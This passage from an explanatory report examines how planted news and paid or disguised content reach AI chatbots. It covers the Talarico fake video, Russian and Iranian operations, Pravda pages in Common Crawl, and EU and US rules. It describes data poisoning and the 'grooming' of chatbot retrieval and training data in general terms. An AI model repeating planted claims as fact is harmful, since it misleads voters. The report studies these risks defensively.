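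The forecast that someone would target the elections was right, since Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the fake video's claims about James Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas. But we don't know from that case how many Texans asked about the video, whether they believed the answer, or whether any of them voted differently.

Two weeks before the Talarico video, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted Russian and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT and fake journalists to place propaganda in real media outlets. It rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, and had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The operations targeted Western media generally, so they aren't evidence about the midterms. But they are a bad sign for chatbots, because an exclusion list won't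 catch a false story in a genuine newspaper, and a chatbot can't warn that no reputable outlet has confirmed a claim if one has published it as fact.

In the Velez experiment, which ran during the campaign, only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the midterms, even though the researchers were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. This makes a large national effect through chatbots unlikely, but the figure excludes search summaries and is weak evidence about a close local race.

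### Poisoning or publicity

Governments, companies and candidates pay for text that they hope chatbots will cite, some of them fairly openly. In a contract filed with the US Justice Department in September 2025, the American firm Clock Tower X agreed to produce websites and other content for the Israeli government, partly to influence how GPT models frame their answers. The contract is public because a 1938 law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), requires people who do such work for foreign governments to register and disclose it.

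The fake American think tank that Nick Cleveland-Stout traced to Israeli government money gave its readers much less information about who was behind it. Someone who opened one of its "reports" would have seen only an organisation that appeared American and independent.

All this can reasonably be treated as ordinary public relations. Press offices have always written for whoever passes information on to the public, and that used to mean journalists. The text may be accurate, in which case it isn't data poisoning as defined here. A ban on writing for chatbots would also apply to a health ministry that publishes clear pages about vaccines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids in advance, which is much the same technique. Holt, too, would be wise to publish a page saying that she took no bribe.

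The main objection is that readers may not be able to tell who is behind a claim. A journalist who gets a press release knows who sent it and can phone someone who disagrees, while a chatbot user sees only a sentence and perhaps a link. FARA requires a label on material that an agent distributes for a foreign government, but readers won't see the label if the chatbot leaves it out of the summary. A hundred reports from one paid office can also look as if they came from separate sources.

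Concealment is therefore a better dividing line than payment. A page that openly names its sponsor is publicity, even when its authors wrote it for a machine. A fake think tank deceives people about who is speaking, even if its reports are accurate. A made-up story about a bribe is poisoning no matter who signs it. The Social Design Agency's copies of Wikipedia, which Baker and Bengani describe as part of a plan that also included phony think tanks, would both disguise their source and spread false claims. Domestic politics will produce harder cases. Velez and colleagues cite a New York Times report from July 2026 that politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them. It is hard to object to a candidate's website that is accurate but very selective.

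### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law against chatbots repeating false news stories, but several rules cover parts of the problem.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions on Russian media | Businesses operating in the EU | Not to broadcast content from RT, Sputnik and other listed outlets, or help others to | Outlets that are not on the list |
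| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them | Assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and give approved researchers access to data | Any general duty to remove lawful falsehoods |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of the training data, and for the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | A list of individual pages |
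| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People who do political or publicity work in the US for foreign governments and other foreign clients | Register, disclose contracts and label material | What a chatbot does with the material |
| California's training data law, in effect since January 2026 | Developers who offer generative AI to Californians | Publish a general description of the training datasets | Whether the data are accurate |

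The EU sanctions are the strictest of these, but lawmakers wrote them in 2022 with television and video platforms in mind. They cover "any content" by a listed outlet, so in principle they cover a copy of an RT article on another site. It is less clear whether a chatbot that paraphrases the article is broadcasting it. Sanctions on organisations that aren't media outlets often only freeze their assets and forbid others to give them money. So although Nilsson-Julien reports that chatbots cited a sanctioned Russian group, the chatbots' owners may not have broken the law.

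The Digital Services Act already covers Google Search and Bing, including the summaries they place above the results. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU in 2025, well above the law's threshold. For planted news, the most useful part of the law may be researchers' access to data, because they could use it to measure how often people ask the questions that auditors worry about.

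The AI Act explicitly requires protection against data poisoning only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. The Commission's template for the public summary of training data asks developers to list the largest websites they crawled themselves, but a developer that got Pravda pages through Common Crawl could probably just name Common Crawl.

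### Who should do what

AI companies should bear most of the responsibility, because only they can see what people ask, what the chatbot retrieved and what went into training. They could reasonably publish aggregate figures on what people ask and give auditors better access, as Alyukov and colleagues propose. They could also tell users when a claim comes from a single source. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 percent for Mistral, so Mistral could improve without any new law.

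Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says people who ask Claude about politics should get accurate and balanced answers. Those aims can conflict when somebody has planted a false story. For example, an answer that presents the false story about Holt's bribe as one side of a dispute is balanced but inaccurate.

Search engines can help because many chatbots depend on them. Some already show a warning when a query falls into a data void. Alyukov and colleagues say these warnings appear inconsistently, and suggest that search engines pass them on to chatbots.

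Archives such as Common Crawl have a weaker duty. DFRLab wants them audited, which seems sensible, but deleting planted pages would be a mistake. DFRLab could count the Pravda pages only because the archive had kept them. An archive could instead label sites with hidden or false ownership and let developers decide what to train on. For comment sections, asking WordPress to change its default settings makes more sense than asking individual bloggers to change theirs.

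### Who decides what is true

The main objection to exclusion lists is that they let companies or governments decide what the public may read. Supporters can answer that an excluded site stays online, but that answer was stronger when people clicked on search results. If most searches end at the AI summary, a site that the summary never uses loses much of its audience. A government that can make a chatbot drop RT can also make it drop an opposition newspaper, and governments in less democratic countries would welcome the precedent.

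Lists can also contain honest mistakes. If one wrongly included Ukrainska Pravda, the newspaper's owners might never find out why chatbots had stopped citing it.

A list can still be justified despite these risks, but a narrow one is better. It should be public, with a way to appeal, and its criteria should be about conduct, such as impersonating a newspaper or hiding who owns a site. Outsiders can check those criteria without deciding who is right about Ukraine. For everything else, a warning is better than a block. Although the Global Disinformation Index tested a list itself, it accepts that a chatbot may cite even a sanctioned site if it names the source and gives context. The list made little difference to Claude's answers in that test, so a company would not lose much by keeping its list short.

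Alarm about planted news can also do harm. It can give propagandists headlines to show their funders. Alyukov and colleagues cite research showing that panic over disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people more sceptical of credible reports and increase support for repressive policies.

Some distrust of chatbots is healthy. Among Americans who have seen AI search summaries, 58 percent trust them at least somewhat, which may be too much trust for subjects that only one site covers. But readers who distrust every answer equally are no better at spotting the false ones, and may turn to worse sources. Alyukov and colleagues therefore want lessons about chatbots' weaknesses to include practical advice on checking a claim. To check the claim about Holt's bribe, a reader would look for a second report that doesn't depend on the first.
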